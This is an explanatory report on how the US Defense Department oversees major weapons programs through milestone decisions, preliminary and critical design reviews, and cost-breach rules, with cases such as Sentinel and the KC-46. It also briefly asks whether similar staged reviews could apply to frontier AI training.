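# Staged Design Reviews in US Defense Acquisition, and Whether They Could Work for Frontier AI Training

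## How the Pentagon buys weapons that do not exist yet

The US Department of Defense (DoD), also called the Department of War since 2025, usually pays a company to design a major weapon, then to build and test it, and receives something troops can use only years later. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, covers 104 programs worth more than $2.4 trillion in its *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026). The 43 major programs that already have a first usable version in service took about 11 years on average to reach that point.

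Because the wait is so long, DoD has developed ways to monitor a contractor's work in progress. The main ones are milestone decisions, at which an official lets a program proceed or holds it back; design reviews; data that the contractor must hand over; and government staff who work in the contractor's plant. All are meant to give the government *insight*, the ability to learn the true state of ongoing work without directing it.

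Officials need insight because the contractor's engineers know which parts of a design worry them, and officials find out only if someone tells them or they go and look. Competition could reduce this imbalance by letting officials compare a contractor's progress with a rival's, but little competition is left. The Department of War's *Acquisition Transformation Strategy*, published in November 2025, counts five major prime contractors developing the most critical weapons, down from 51.

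The Pentagon also spends money on a system long before it works. The Space Force spent over 13 years and more than $7 billion on OCX, a new ground control system for GPS satellites, before giving up on it in April 2026, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026). Mistakes cost more to fix the later someone finds them, because finished hardware is more expensive to change than a drawing. The KC-46, which refuels other aircraft in flight, reached the Air Force with defects that could damage stealth aircraft during refueling. In 2019 GAO reported that developing the fixes would take three to four years and refitting up to 106 aircraft would take a few more, and that the Air Force expected to pay more than $300 million of the cost.

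Some of the Pentagon's ignorance is its own doing, and better access to the contractor would not fix it. Officials have a reason to sign large contracts quickly, because uncommitted money may go to another program. GAO also found that programs pass their early reviews on "paperwork and promises" and optimistic assumptions.

### Who can see what, and who can stop what

The *program office* is the government team that manages one weapon program and deals with the contractor every day. It sees more of the program than anyone else in government, including test results, schedules, drawings, and the arguments in meetings. Its contracting officer can reject work that falls short of the contract or withhold money. On the KC-46, the Air Force withheld 20 percent of the payment for each aircraft until Boeing fixed the defects. But the program office cannot move its own program into the next phase.

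The program office's counterpart is the *prime contractor*, the company that signs the contract with the government. The prime hires subcontractors for much of the work. The government has no contract with those firms, so the program office usually learns of trouble at a subcontractor through the prime, if at all. However, officials may inspect subcontractors' plants as well as the prime's under a standard contract clause, the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Inspection of Research and Development-Cost-Reimbursement* (2001).

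The *milestone decision authority* is the official who decides whether a program may enter its next phase. For some of the largest programs this is the under secretary for acquisition, and for most others it is a senior official in one of the military services. *Major Capability Acquisition* (2020), the Department of Defense instruction that governs major programs, makes this official the "sole and final" authority; boards and staff only advise. Because the decision authority sees little of the daily work and depends on what others report at the review, a major program must also undergo an independent cost estimate and an independent technical risk assessment. The people who make the technical assessment are outside both the program and its chain of command, according to the Defense Acquisition University guide *Technical Reviews and Risk Assessments*.

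The Pentagon is changing that chain of command by turning its program executive offices into "portfolio acquisition executives", according to *Acquisition reform means a focus on Warfighter success* (Lopez, 2026). Each executive is accountable for a group of related programs and has a direct line of authority to their program managers.

Staff from the Defense Contract Management Agency (DCMA) monitor contractors' work, often inside their plants. They see the production line and the contractor's own quality records. When a contractor violates a contract requirement, DCMA staff can issue a formal notice called a corrective action request, but they cannot cancel a program or stop it from entering the next phase.

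Congress has the most power because it approves the money each year, but it sees the least detail. It relies on GAO and on reports that DoD must send. In January 2024, for example, DoD notified Congress that the unit cost of Sentinel, the planned replacement for the Minuteman III nuclear missile, had passed a critical limit. By June 2025 the program's estimated cost was more than $129 billion, nearly $35 billion above the first estimate, but the Air Force is restructuring the program rather than ending it.

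### From Milestone A to production

DoD treats a program as a major one if it expects to spend more than $1 billion on research, development and testing, or more than $4.5 billion on procurement, in 2024 dollars. Such a program normally runs in this order:

> Milestone A → technology maturation → preliminary design review (PDR) → Milestone B → detailed design → critical design review (CDR) → prototypes and testing → Milestone C → production

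Before Milestone A, officials compare ways of meeting a military need and choose a concept. Milestone A opens the *technology maturation and risk reduction* phase, in which several companies normally compete to show that their new technologies work under realistic conditions. At the preliminary design review (PDR), engineers examine whether the basic design is sound enough to develop in detail. If the decision authority waives the PDR in this phase, the program holds it as early as possible in the next one, after the main commitment has been made.

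At Milestone B, the government decides to start full development and commits most of its development money, once the program has met a legal test of readiness. The decision authority also approves a *baseline*, an agreed description of the program that officials may change only by a recorded procedure. The contractor then completes the detailed design during *engineering and manufacturing development*. The critical design review (CDR) determines whether that design is complete enough to build and test. After the review, the contractor starts making hardware or writing code for pre-production versions.

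Milestone C authorizes production, initially at a low rate. Military users test early units, and DoD's director of operational test and evaluation gives an opinion on whether the weapon is effective, suitable and survivable. The decision authority must have that opinion before allowing full-rate production, but does not have to follow it.

This scheme fits ships and spacecraft badly because each one costs too much to build only for testing. The first one built is tested and then goes into service. For these programs, the decision authority may combine Milestones B and C, committing to development and first production at once without a tested prototype.

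The whole sequence is one of six routes, which DoD calls pathways. The *middle tier of acquisition* is for prototypes and equipment that a program can finish within five years. The *software pathway* is for programs that deliver working code in frequent releases, starting within about a year. The other three cover urgent needs, business systems and services.

The middle tier has no Milestone A, B or C, and its speed may somewhat reduce insight into programs. Staff in the operational test office told GAO they were concerned that the services could use the middle tier to avoid certain testing requirements.

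GAO criticizes the major-program sequence too. It thinks a program that fixes its cost, schedule and performance goals years ahead is likely to deliver something late and out of date. The successful companies it studied reconsider the case for each product at least every six months, and they withhold the largest sums until they have validated a design for a first useful version. This is an argument against rigid baselines more than against stages, since those companies, if anything, check more often than DoD does and tie money more tightly to results.

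### How the contract changes what the government may see

Under a *cost-reimbursement* contract, the government pays the contractor's allowable costs as they arise, up to a ceiling, usually with a fee on top. Under a *firm-fixed-price* contract, it pays an agreed sum whatever the work costs. In the *FAR Overhaul*, the current rewrite of the federal purchasing rules, fixed prices are the default. Officials may use cost reimbursement only when they cannot define the requirement or estimate the cost well enough to fix a price, which is the case for much weapons development. They may not use it for commercial products. An executive order of April 30, 2026 requires agency heads to approve a written justification for large contracts that are not fixed-price ($100 million or more at DoD), but it exempts research contracts and the pre-production development of major systems.

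A *fixed-price incentive* contract lies between the two. Suppose the parties agree on a target cost of $100 million, a target profit of $10 million and a ceiling price of $120 million, and the contractor bears 40 percent of any overrun. If the work costs $110 million, the profit falls to $6 million and the government pays $116 million. If it costs $130 million, the government pays the $120 million ceiling and the contractor loses $10 million. The KC-46 tanker's $4.4 billion development contract is of this kind, according to GAO's *KC-46 Tanker Aircraft* (2012). The contract has largely capped what the Air Force pays for development, but the Air Force did not get a working tanker on time.

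Access to the contractor's accounts depends on who carries the cost risk. The U.S. Code's *Examination of records of contractor* lets an agency inspect the plant and audit the records of a contractor on a cost-reimbursement or incentive contract, and of subcontractors on similar terms. Under a firm-fixed-price contract, the agency may examine records only to check cost or pricing data that the contractor had to certify as accurate.

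The government has nearly the same access to the work under a fixed-price contract as under a cost-reimbursement one. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Inspection of Research and Development-Fixed-Price* (1996) has almost the same wording as the cost-reimbursement clause, and lets the government inspect and test the work wherever and whenever practicable, including while it is still going on. So an official on a fixed-price development contract loses sight of much of the spending but can still inspect the hardware. Officials may not use that access, though, because the contractor bears any overruns above the price.

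### Technology readiness levels

People at a review need a common way to state how far along a technology is. DoD uses *technology readiness levels* (TRLs), a scale from 1, where someone has observed the basic principle, to 9, where the technology has worked in actual use. GAO considers a technology mature at level 7, which means roughly that a prototype has worked in the setting where the military will use it. For satellites, GAO accepts level 6 because it is hard to test a part in space before launch.

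The F-15EX, a new version of an established fighter, entered the middle tier with its critical technologies at level 7 or higher and moved to full-rate production within five years. By contrast, 18 of the 40 programs that entered the middle tier between 2018 and 2025 brought technologies at level 6 or below, some as low as 3 or 4, and GAO found that such programs struggled to produce anything the military could field. This comparison slightly overstates the benefit of starting at a high level, because updating a proven aircraft is easier than inventing something new.

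The scale is also useless until someone lists the technologies to score. The Army did not name the critical technologies of its XM30 infantry vehicle until seven years after the program joined the middle tier, and it then judged several of them immature.

### Insight and approval

*Approval* is the power to refuse permission or money for the next stage. Two programs show that people can have this power without knowing the state of the work, or know it without being able to act.

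GAO could examine the Navy's Constellation-class frigate program and make recommendations, but the Navy did not need its approval. GAO's auditors have a legal right to examine a contractor's records relating to a contract and to interview employees about them. They found that the ship's design was unstable and urged the Navy to assess whether the design was complete before starting to build the second ship. The Navy, which controlled the money, committed more than $3.4 billion to six ships before the basic and functional design was complete. In November 2025, it ended work on four of them.

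Boeing had to redesign the KC-46 tanker's remote vision system, the cameras and screens that the operator uses to guide the refueling boom. In 2022 GAO found that the Air Force planned to close the preliminary design review, and take on financial responsibility for the new design, without assessing its technology readiness level or testing a prototype in an operational setting. The Air Force could have kept the review open, but it had not gathered the evidence it needed to decide whether to do so.

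A *frontier model* is an AI model at or near the most capable of its time. Like a weapons contractor, its developer spends heavily on something that outsiders can seldom examine until late in the work. People therefore ask whether its training could be reviewed in similar stages, with planned points at which someone outside the training team examines the evidence. The government usually neither buys such a model nor writes its specification, so it could not simply rely on the rights that a defense contract gives it.

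## Milestone decisions: who may let a program proceed, and on what record

Under title 10 of the U.S. Code, as it stood in August 2025, the milestone decision authority must consider a list of factors before letting a major program pass Milestone A or Milestone B. Title 10 sets no such list for Milestone C but requires the official to report to Congress afterwards. Congress rewrote the rules for A and B in December 2024, and the biggest change was to what the official must sign at Milestone B.

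### Milestone A

Before Milestone A, the official must ensure that enough is known about the program to justify the technology maturation and risk reduction phase, and that sound plans exist for moving from that phase to development. Earlier trade-offs among cost, schedule, feasibility and performance must also "not overly constrain future trade space", meaning planners should not have ruled out too many designs before anyone has tried them.

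The official then has to confirm having considered seven factors. Four are whether the program has an approved requirements document, market research, a plan to reduce each known risk, and some planning for maintenance. For a fifth, the military service must have submitted a cost estimate for the weapon's whole life, and the program must have enough resources to finish the phase. There should also be an *analysis of alternatives*, a study comparing different ways to meet the same need, although early experiments with a combatant commander (an officer who would command the forces using the weapon) can now replace it. The last factor is anything else the official thinks relevant.

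Parts of this scheme date from the Weapon Systems Acquisition Reform Act of 2009. The act barred programs from starting between Milestones A and B without passing the Milestone A test. It also created the post of Director of Cost Assessment and Program Evaluation (CAPE), who runs the Pentagon's independent cost office, and required the director to agree to the cost estimate at Milestone A. Current law no longer requires that agreement at Milestone A but still requires it at Milestone B.

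### Milestone B and its fifteen factors

Before Milestone B, the U.S. Code requires the official to ensure that the program has enough information to justify full development and sound plans for reaching production. The program must also be affordable, per unit and over its whole life, after trade-offs that the service's civilian secretary and military chief both accept.

The official must also confirm having considered fifteen factors, which fall into five groups:

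- Design and technology: whether the program has had a preliminary design review (PDR), followed by a formal assessment or an equivalent, and whether its technology has worked in a "relevant environment".
- Cost: whether the program is affordable compared with other ways of doing the mission, whether its cost and schedule estimates are reasonable, whether it has an estimated unit cost and a date for first usable capability, and whether it can expect funding.
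- Need: market research, the analysis of alternatives or early experiments, and a review by the Joint Requirements Oversight Council, a board of senior officers that examines what the services ask for.
- Support in service: the costs and risks of keeping the weapon running, an approved plan for doing so, an estimate of the repair work that DoD must be able to do itself, and plans to acquire technical data.
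- Compliance: DoD's own policies and, for ships, a separate statute on naval vessels.

A *relevant environment* simulates the conditions that matter in real use, such as heat or vibration. Demonstrating a technology in one corresponds roughly to technology readiness level 6, one level below where GAO usually calls a technology mature. A program can therefore meet the legal standard and still fail GAO's. The Long Range Standoff missile (LRSO), a nuclear cruise missile, started development with technologies that GAO considered immature. About five years later, two of its six critical technologies were still immature.

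The CAPE director must concur with the estimates, so that a program cannot rely on its own figures alone. Independent estimates can differ greatly from the program's. The Office of the Secretary of Defense, which includes CAPE, and the Air Force differed by $1.9 billion on the cost of producing LRSO. Program officials have now accepted the higher estimate as the right basis for their fiscal 2027 budget request.

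### From certifying to considering

The 2009 act required a PDR before Milestone B. The official had to assess the results and then certify that the program had a high likelihood of accomplishing its mission. That certification requirement was still in the law in January 2024, the version FindLaw reproduces, but Section 807 of Public Law 118-159, the December 2024 defense authorization act, replaced it.

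| | Before December 2024 | After |
|---|---|---|
| Overall judgment | Official certifies a "high likelihood" of accomplishing the mission | Official confirms having considered fifteen factors |
| Technology | Official certifies that it has worked in a relevant environment, based on an independent risk assessment | Official considers whether it has; no mention of an independent assessment |
| Unit cost | Within a set target, unless the official raises the target | Program has an estimate |
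| Technical data | Program has acted to get the data under contract | Program plans to act |
| Waiver | Possible for critical national security needs | None |
| Delegation | Forbidden | No mention |
| Sent to Congress | Cost estimates, independent estimates and a summary of technical risks | Written record of the decision; the rest on request |

Officials used to certify a high likelihood of success, a prediction that Congress could later hold against them. The new text requires them only to consider factors such as whether the technology works, and to confirm that they did so, which involves no prediction. Read literally, it lets an official conclude that the technology has not worked in a relevant environment and approve the program anyway. A cautious lawyer might still advise against signing unless each factor is true, because the factors are worded as accomplished facts.

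Major programs still undergo an independent technical risk assessment, but the official no longer has to base the finding about technology on it. The change on technical data also matters because the government has the most bargaining power before it signs a development contract, and it gives up that advantage if it plans to ask for the data later.

However, the old certification did not stop weak programs from proceeding. The Sentinel missile passed Milestone B in September 2020, when the certification rule was in force, and within four years its estimated cost had risen 81 percent. LRSO also entered development under that rule. Two cases cannot show that the certification never made an official hesitate, since a program held back for another year attracts less attention than one that fails. But "high likelihood" had no numerical threshold, and an official who wanted to approve a program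 could usually find grounds for claiming it.

The old law also let the official waive parts of the certification if DoD could not otherwise meet critical national security objectives. The reasons went to Congress within 30 days, the official reviewed the program every year until it met the requirements, and budget documents had to state prominently that it had not met them all. The new text has no waiver, so every approval needs a signed record covering all fifteen factors. The official must also *ensure* that there is enough information and that the program is affordable, which is a stronger duty than considering those questions.

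On balance the gate is somewhat weaker, mostly because the official has to commit to less on the record. The official has the same power to refuse as before, but can more easily disregard an independent assessment that contradicts the program office, and Congress will not see the disagreement unless it knows to ask.

### Milestone C

Milestones apply to programs, and a single aircraft can have several programs. In September 2026 the Air Force approved the B-52 bomber's engine replacement to enter engineering and manufacturing development, the phase that follows Milestone B, and at the same time approved low-rate production of the bomber's new radar, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force moves key B-52 engine and radar upgrades forward* (2026).

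The U.S. Code requires only a brief summary report to Congress within 15 days of production approval. The report must give the service's cost and schedule estimates alongside the independent ones, summarize the risks in production and fielding, and assess whether developmental testing was sufficient. Congressional committees can ask for the underlying documents, including the independent technical risk assessment. Since the 2024 change, Congress automatically receives more detail about the decision to produce a weapon than about the decision to develop it, even though a program is cheaper to stop at the earlier decision.

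DoD policy sets the conditions for entering production, and the department can change that policy without asking Congress. The policy's section on Milestone C, the decision to enter production, sets no minimum amount of test evidence. The Air Force planned to decide in April 2026 whether to begin low-rate production of the T-7A, a training jet. GAO found that the Air Force would have limited test information by then. The program planned to finish qualifying the escape system after the decision, and it expected to first test the aircraft in flight together with its ground-based training system in July 2027.

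### What follows approval

When granting approval at Milestone A or B, the decision authority signs a written record of the decision, which must state that the authority considered the listed factors. The authority must also keep records of the basis for the decision. Within 15 days, the signed record goes to the armed services and appropriations committees of both houses. If a committee asks, the authority must explain the reasons for the approval.

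For Milestone B approvals, the U.S. Code also requires the program manager to "immediately notify" the decision authority of any change that alters the basis for the approval or takes the program well away from the material on which the authority relied. If a cost estimate assumed that the Air Force could reuse its old launch silos, and engineers then found that it could not, the manager would have to report that without waiting for the next milestone. The decision authority may then rescind the approval if it is no longer valid.

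The weak point is that the person who must report the bad news runs the program that could lose its approval, and may also depend on a contractor with its own reasons to wait. Even after a frank report, the decision authority may choose to do nothing. A second trigger leaves less to anyone's discretion.

### Nunn-McCurdy breaches

Congress passed the Nunn-McCurdy Act in the early 1980s, and it is named after Senator Sam Nunn and Representative Dave McCurdy. Under it, DoD must notify Congress when a major program's unit cost grows past certain thresholds. *Unit cost* can mean the program's entire acquisition cost divided by the number of units, or the procurement cost alone divided by the number bought. When Sentinel breached the law in January 2024, the thresholds were as follows:

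| Type of breach | Growth over current baseline | Growth over original baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Significant | 15% | 30% |
| Critical | 25% | 50% |

A program is in breach if it exceeds either figure in a row of the table. Growth is also measured against the original baseline because programs revise their baselines. Suppose a missile has an original baseline of $100 million per unit, the program resets the baseline to $125 million, and the estimate then climbs to $152 million. Growth over the current baseline is about 22 percent, which alone would be only a significant breach. Growth over the original baseline is 52 percent, so the breach is critical.

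A significant breach leads to a report. After a critical breach, the program ends unless the secretary of defense certifies that it is essential to national security, that no acceptable alternative costs less, and that the new estimates are reasonable. The secretary must also certify that the program matters more than the ones that will lose money to pay for it, and that its management can control further cost growth.

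The 2009 act made termination the default. If a program survives, DoD must generally restructure it, rescind its latest milestone approval and grant a new one before the program can proceed normally. The breach law is a stronger check than the milestone statute, which only permits the authority to rescind an approval. But the breach law applies only to cost, so a weapon that stays within its budget and does not work will not trigger it.

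### Sentinel loses its Milestone B

William LaPlante, then the under secretary for acquisition, announced in July 2024 that Sentinel's review was complete. He certified that the missile was critical to national defense and could continue, but rescinded its Milestone B approval and ordered a restructuring, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Sentinel ICBM to Have First Launch in 2027*. The review estimated the cost at $140.9 billion, or about $214 million for each of the 659 planned missiles, including a share of the silos and command centers. Breaking Defense (2025) reports that the increase was roughly 81 percent, far beyond either critical threshold. GAO later reported a lower total, $129 billion, and neither figure is final.

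Officials blame the breach more on the construction work than on the missile. The Air Force had hoped to reuse much of the Minuteman III's infrastructure but found much of it too old or too expensive to upgrade, according to Hadley's *Air Force May Buy Land for 120 New Sentinel ICBM Silos* (2026). In spring 2025 it decided to build 450 new silos. The technical factors at Milestone B would probably not have caught this, because they are about whether new technology works, and the problem was 55-year-old silos. A more skeptical cost estimate might have caught it. Planning was also part of the problem. GAO wants the program to correct the deficiencies behind the breach before it regains approval, partly by developing an integrated master schedule, a single plan for all the work.

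The rescission removed the program's authorization for full development and left it without a settled cost or schedule, but engineers have continued to design the silo and launch control center and to test parts of the missile on the ground. Several components had problems in those tests that may lead to design changes. The missile was originally due to be operational in 2029, but Air Force Times' *US Air Force sees early 2030s rollout for revamped Sentinel nuclear missile* (2026) reports that this date slipped first to 2030 and then to the early 2030s.

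In September 2025 the Air Force still planned to make a new Milestone B decision in 2027. By February 2026 it had moved the date up to the end of 2026, according to its *Delivering deterrence*. Gen. Dale White, who oversees the program, told Breaking Defense, "We certainly have not lowered the bar."

GAO's assessment in July gives some reason to doubt that the program will be ready. Only 4 of its 15 critical technologies were mature. The list had included 18 the year before, and officials said they had shortened it to focus on technologies that needed maturing and leave out large engineering efforts. About 18 percent of the software code was complete, and the total had barely changed since late 2024 because the team had gone back to working on requirements. The program had no approved cybersecurity strategy. GAO was unsure whether even the cost and schedule estimates from the 2024 review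 were reliable.

The cost estimate may be the harder obstacle. Milestone B approval requires estimates that the CAPE director concurs with, and in September 2026 new figures were still not ready, according to Aviation Week's *USAF Sentinel Design Matures And Tests Continue Ahead Of Key Decision*. On October 9 the Air Force launched a website for a new environmental study, which covers the possible purchase of land for as many as 120 of the 450 silos. The Air Force will have trouble estimating the cost of those silos until it knows where they will go.

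The Air Force does have a case for moving early. Its revised test plan starts in 2027 with five launches from an above-ground pad, so engineers should learn how the missile flies well before the first silo launch in 2030. Under the 2024 rule, the decision authority could approve Sentinel with most of its critical technologies still immature, as long as the record shows that the official considered their maturity. The old rule would have required the official either to certify that the technology had worked in a relevant environment or to waive that requirement and tell Congress why.

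### Who holds the decision after the 2025 and 2026 reforms

In a memo on November 7, 2025, the secretary of defense set out to turn the Defense Acquisition System into a "Warfighting Acquisition System" that fields weapons faster. The strategy DoD published that month shifts management to portfolios of programs and calls for replacing the analysis of alternatives, which the law lists as a factor at both Milestone A and Milestone B. The 2024 amendments allow officials to rely on early experiments instead.

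Section 1802 of the fiscal 2026 defense authorization act, which President Trump signed on December 18, 2025, codifies the new portfolio acquisition executives and their direct authority over program managers, according to Wilson's *FY 2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2025). The House Armed Services Committee's *Reforming Acquisition to Deliver for Our Warfighters* presents this as a way to speed up decisions by centralizing management. War on the Rocks is more cautious about the act as a whole, noting that many of its reforms are policy guidance whose success depends on how DoD carries them out.

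DoD can centralize management without moving the milestone decision. The milestone statutes define the decision authority only as the official DoD has designated to make acquisition decisions for the program, and they do not specify a rank. DoD Instruction 5000.02, in the 2022 version that GAO cites, lets that official set the decision points and procedures for each program. So there is already considerable room to change how a milestone works while the law stays the same. DoD amended the instruction again in April 2026.

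If portfolio executives come to make milestone decisions for their own programs, there will be less separation between running a program and approving it. An executive who refuses Milestone B would be turning down the work of people who report to them, on a schedule they are accountable for meeting. The argument in favor is that the executive would know the program much better than an official who sees it only at reviews. An executive with several programs could also move effort from a failing one to a better one, which makes refusal easier than it is for someone whose career depends on a single weapon. The outcome will probably depend on how much weight executives give to the independent cost and technical assessments, which would be the main evidence from outside their own chain of command.

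## Preliminary and critical design reviews: what is examined and what counts as passing

Milestone decision authorities learn about a weapon's design largely through two reviews that the program office holds with the contractor, the preliminary design review (PDR) and the critical design review (CDR). At each review, engineers compare the design with the government's requirements and then set part of the weapon's description as a baseline.

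Neither the preliminary nor the critical design review releases money. *Technical Maturity Points*, a table of DoD's reviews and milestones, lists the result of each design review as a "recommendation" and the result of Milestone B as a "decision".

### The three baselines

The baseline that the decision authority approves at Milestone B describes the program as a whole. Engineers also keep three technical baselines, which describe the weapon itself. The Department of Defense's *Systems Engineering Guidebook* (2022) defines them roughly as follows:

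- The *functional baseline* states what the whole system must do and how the government will verify that it does. The program normally fixes it at the system functional review, which comes before the PDR.
- The *allocated baseline* divides those requirements among the parts of the system, down to each item of hardware or software that engineers manage separately. It also covers the interfaces between parts. The program fixes it at the PDR.
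- The *product baseline* is the detailed design, including the physical characteristics that a factory must reproduce. The program fixes a first version at the CDR, and a later audit checks it against a finished item.

Suppose the Air Force wants a cruise missile that flies 1,000 kilometers at 800 kilometers per hour. The flight takes 1.25 hours. If the engine burns at most 80 kilograms of fuel an hour, the missile needs 100 kilograms, or 110 with a 10 percent reserve. At 0.8 kilograms per liter, that is 137.5 liters. The range requirement then appears in each baseline in a different form:

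| Baseline | What it contains about range | Fixed at |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | The missile flies at least 1,000 km at 800 km/h, which the government will verify by flight test | System functional review |
| Allocated | The engine burns at most 80 kg of fuel an hour; the tank holds at least 137.5 liters; the airframe's drag stays under a set limit | PDR |
| Product | The drawing of a 140-liter tank gives its dimensions, alloy, wall thickness, welding method and leak test | CDR |

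Engineers must be able to trace the requirement in both directions. If someone wants a smaller tank to make room for a larger warhead, the trace shows that the missile would lose range. Engineers also should not do significant work at one level until the baselines above it are complete and stable, according to EZ-pdh's *Systems Engineering Fundamentals Part 1 Help*, a reprint of a training text. A team that draws the tank before anyone has set the engine's fuel limit may have to redraw it.

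### Where the rules come from

Today's reviews developed from MIL-STD-1521B, a 1985 military standard that set out the content of the PDR and CDR in detail. DoD canceled it in April 1995, but *Specifying Initial Design Review (IDR) and Final Design Review (FDR) Criteria* (Lapham, 2006) reports that programs were still using it as guidance a decade later. The standard was written for projects in which a team finishes each step of development before starting the next, an approach that suits airframes better than most modern software.

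Its nearest successor is IEEE 15288.2, an industry standard that DoD has adopted but does not require programs to use. The binding rule is the Department of Defense's engineering instruction, *DoDI 5000.88* (2020), which requires a PDR and a CDR unless the official who approves the program's engineering plan waives them. The Department of War's *DoW Issuances* still listed the instruction in September 2026, with no changes since its publication. But one PDR criterion depends on the joint requirements process that DoD replaced in January 2026, according to DAU's *Policies and Guides Change Log*.

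### The preliminary design review

Preparation for a PDR starts years ahead with the *systems engineering plan*, which the program's lead systems engineer writes. The plan must include entry criteria (what has to be true before a review starts) and exit criteria (what has to be true before it ends). DAU's *Preliminary Design Review (PDR)* gives Milestone A as the deadline for writing the PDR's criteria. DoD sends the plan to companies with its request for proposals, so a contractor can read the criteria before it signs a contract. The under secretary for research and engineering approves the plan for programs that answer to the under secretary for acquisition.

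The contract must also require the review, because the federal purchasing rules do not. The Department of Defense Inspector General's *The Critical Design Review Process for Major Defense Acquisition Programs* (1992), an audit of six programs, describes one whose contract did not. The Army's plan for EPLRS, a system that reports the positions of troops, called for a CDR, but the contract asked only for a "detailed design review" and cited no objective criteria for it. With the program office's permission, the contractor replaced that review with two program reviews and a production readiness review, which did not cover the same material.

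Before the meeting, the contractor should supply the specifications for each part, the documents that define interfaces, the performance and hazard analyses, and an updated cost model. Engineers usually review the main parts of a complex weapon one at a time, such as a missile's engine and then its guidance, before reviewing the whole system. The system-level review should not begin until the program has met the entry criteria and closed the action items from earlier reviews.

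The military service chooses the chair, who may be the program manager, the systems engineer or another expert. The Department of Defense suggests inviting the contracting officer, DCMA staff, the chief tester, future users, engineers from the service's technical leadership, and people from other programs that depend on this one. It also asks the program manager to include people who can judge objectively whether the criteria have been met. This matters most when the program manager is the chair, because the chair decides when the review is complete.

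A reviewer who finds a gap files a *request for action*. On the missile, an engineer might point out that the fuel calculation assumes calm air and ask the contractor to repeat it with headwinds. The systems engineer assigns each request to someone and recommends closing the review once the work is done. The inspector general wanted every program office to keep its own record of each problem, the approved action, the due date, and whether the contract already covers the work, which determines who pays. Two of the six programs had left this record to their contractors.

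When the chair closes the preliminary design review (PDR), the allocated baseline comes under formal control and the contractor can start detailed design. Completion also establishes that the technical data are good enough to work from, the remaining risks are acceptable, and the independent cost estimate reflects this design. The estimate and the review both inform the Milestone B decision.

### The critical design review

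At the CDR, engineers go through the same procedure in finer detail, down to the smallest parts of the system. They do not expect a complete working weapon. They judge its likely performance from analysis and from tests of prototypes or individual parts. Some of the criteria that the Department of Defense suggests show how much more the contractor must have finished by then:

| Subject | At the PDR | At the CDR |
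|---|---|---|
| Design | The preliminary design satisfies every requirement in the functional baseline | The detailed design satisfies every requirement in the allocated baseline |
| Critical safety items | Engineers have identified all of them | All of them have complete drawings, specifications and instructions |
| Manufacturing | Engineers have defined most of the processes | Critical processes have control plans, and tooling is available for the pilot line |
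| Software | Engineers have defined every unit | Documents are complete enough for coding to proceed |
| Cost | The preliminary design fits the production budget | The independent estimate is consistent with the initial product baseline |
| Earlier actions | Problems from reviews of individual parts are in action plans | The program has closed every action from the PDR |

Few of DoD's criteria contain a number, and many depend on words such as "acceptable", "adequate" or "sufficiently complete". Under the guidebook, each program should write measurable versions into its own plan. For example, "risks are at an acceptable level" could become "no open risk would add more than three months to the schedule". A program that copies the general wording will find it easy to pass. An Air Force directorate that buys business software has tried the simpler approach of turning the criteria into yes-or-no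 questions. Under its *Critical Design Review Checklist* (2018), anyone who answers no must explain why.

Completing the CDR also transfers control of the detailed design from the contractor to the program manager. Until then, the contractor can make major changes by itself. The government does not necessarily receive all the technical data when it takes control. The design of supporting equipment, such as simulators, often lags behind that of the weapon, so DoD warns program offices against announcing that all detailed design is finished.

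The next milestone after the CDR is Milestone C. If a CDR goes badly, the program manager has to stop the work or use the contract to get the problems fixed, unless a more senior official intervenes.

### The separate assessment for the decision authority

For most of the history of these reviews, the decision authority learned the results from the program manager's reports. Auditors from the Department of Defense Inspector General read nine such reports on Joint STARS, an Air Force radar aircraft, and found only two comments on the results of its CDR. The reports covered the period from the start of that review until March 1992. One comment was that the software test portion had been "successfully completed", when 66 actions were still open. The auditors believed that a senior committee had approved an early purchase of Joint STARS parts without knowing the state of the review.

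On February 24, 2011, Frank Kendall, then DoD's second-ranking acquisition official, ended the requirement that program managers of the largest programs write a report after the CDR. Under his memo, which Liang (2011) reproduces in *Review Tweak*, staff from the Pentagon's systems engineering office would instead attend the review and write a brief assessment of the design's maturity and technical risks. Program managers had to invite them and give them the review documents.

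Kendall justified the change on grounds of efficiency and did not mention independence, but it gave the decision authority a source of information without a stake in the program. Program managers have strong reasons to call a review a success, because their schedules depend on it and contractors often earn incentive payments for completing it. The change may have made the reports less detailed. AcqNotes' *Critical Design Review* describes the older kind of report as including the share of manufacturing documents that were complete and any problem that could break the program's cost or schedule limits. Kendall also required staff to coordinate the draft with the program manager before sending it up, which lets the manager correct errors but also argue for softer wording.

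An independent assessment now follows both reviews. The law calls for one after the PDR, but only DoD policy requires one after the CDR, according to the Department of Defense's *PDR and CDR Assessments*. The assessors report on the weapon's expected performance and schedule and technical risks. They also judge how well the program ran the review, so a decision authority can learn that a program passed a poorly run review. This judgment covers whether the right experts took part, whether the design met the entry and exit criteria, and which requests for action remain open.

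The assessors' independence varies by program. Under the Department of Defense's 2020 instruction, the office of the under secretary for research and engineering assesses programs that answer to the under secretary for acquisition. The military service assesses other major programs, and a senior official of the same service usually makes the milestone decision. The independent technical risk assessment has a stricter independence rule, but it comes before milestone and production decisions, so the CDR does not require one.

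### The 90 percent drawings measure

The best-known measure in a CDR is the share of engineering drawings ready to release to the factory, for which GAO proposed a passing mark of 90 percent in 2002. GAO's *Best Practices* compares five weapon programs with companies such as Caterpillar and Cummins, which finished at least 90 percent of their drawings before paying for factory-built prototypes. A complete drawing package specifies shapes, materials, interfaces, critical manufacturing processes and testing requirements. At Caterpillar, designers and manufacturing staff signed the drawings to certify that the factory could make the product the next day if necessary.

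Among the weapon programs, the AIM-9X air-to-air missile had 95 percent of its drawings complete at its CDR, while the F-22 fighter had 26 percent and the Patriot PAC-3 missile had 21. The Air Force nevertheless declared the F-22's design stable in 1995, and the program did not reach 90 percent until 1998. The measure fits the F/A-18E/F fighter less well, because it had only 56 percent and still came close to its cost and schedule targets. GAO's explanation is that the aircraft was a new version of an existing one and that most of the drawings showing how its large sections fit together were complete.

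The percentage depends on a forecast of how many drawings the weapon will need. Suppose a program expects to need 10,000 drawings and has 6,500 ready, or 65 percent. If engineers then discover that the design needs 12,000, the same 6,500 drawings make up only 54 percent. To reach 90 percent, the team now needs 10,800 drawings, so it has 4,300 left to finish instead of 2,500.

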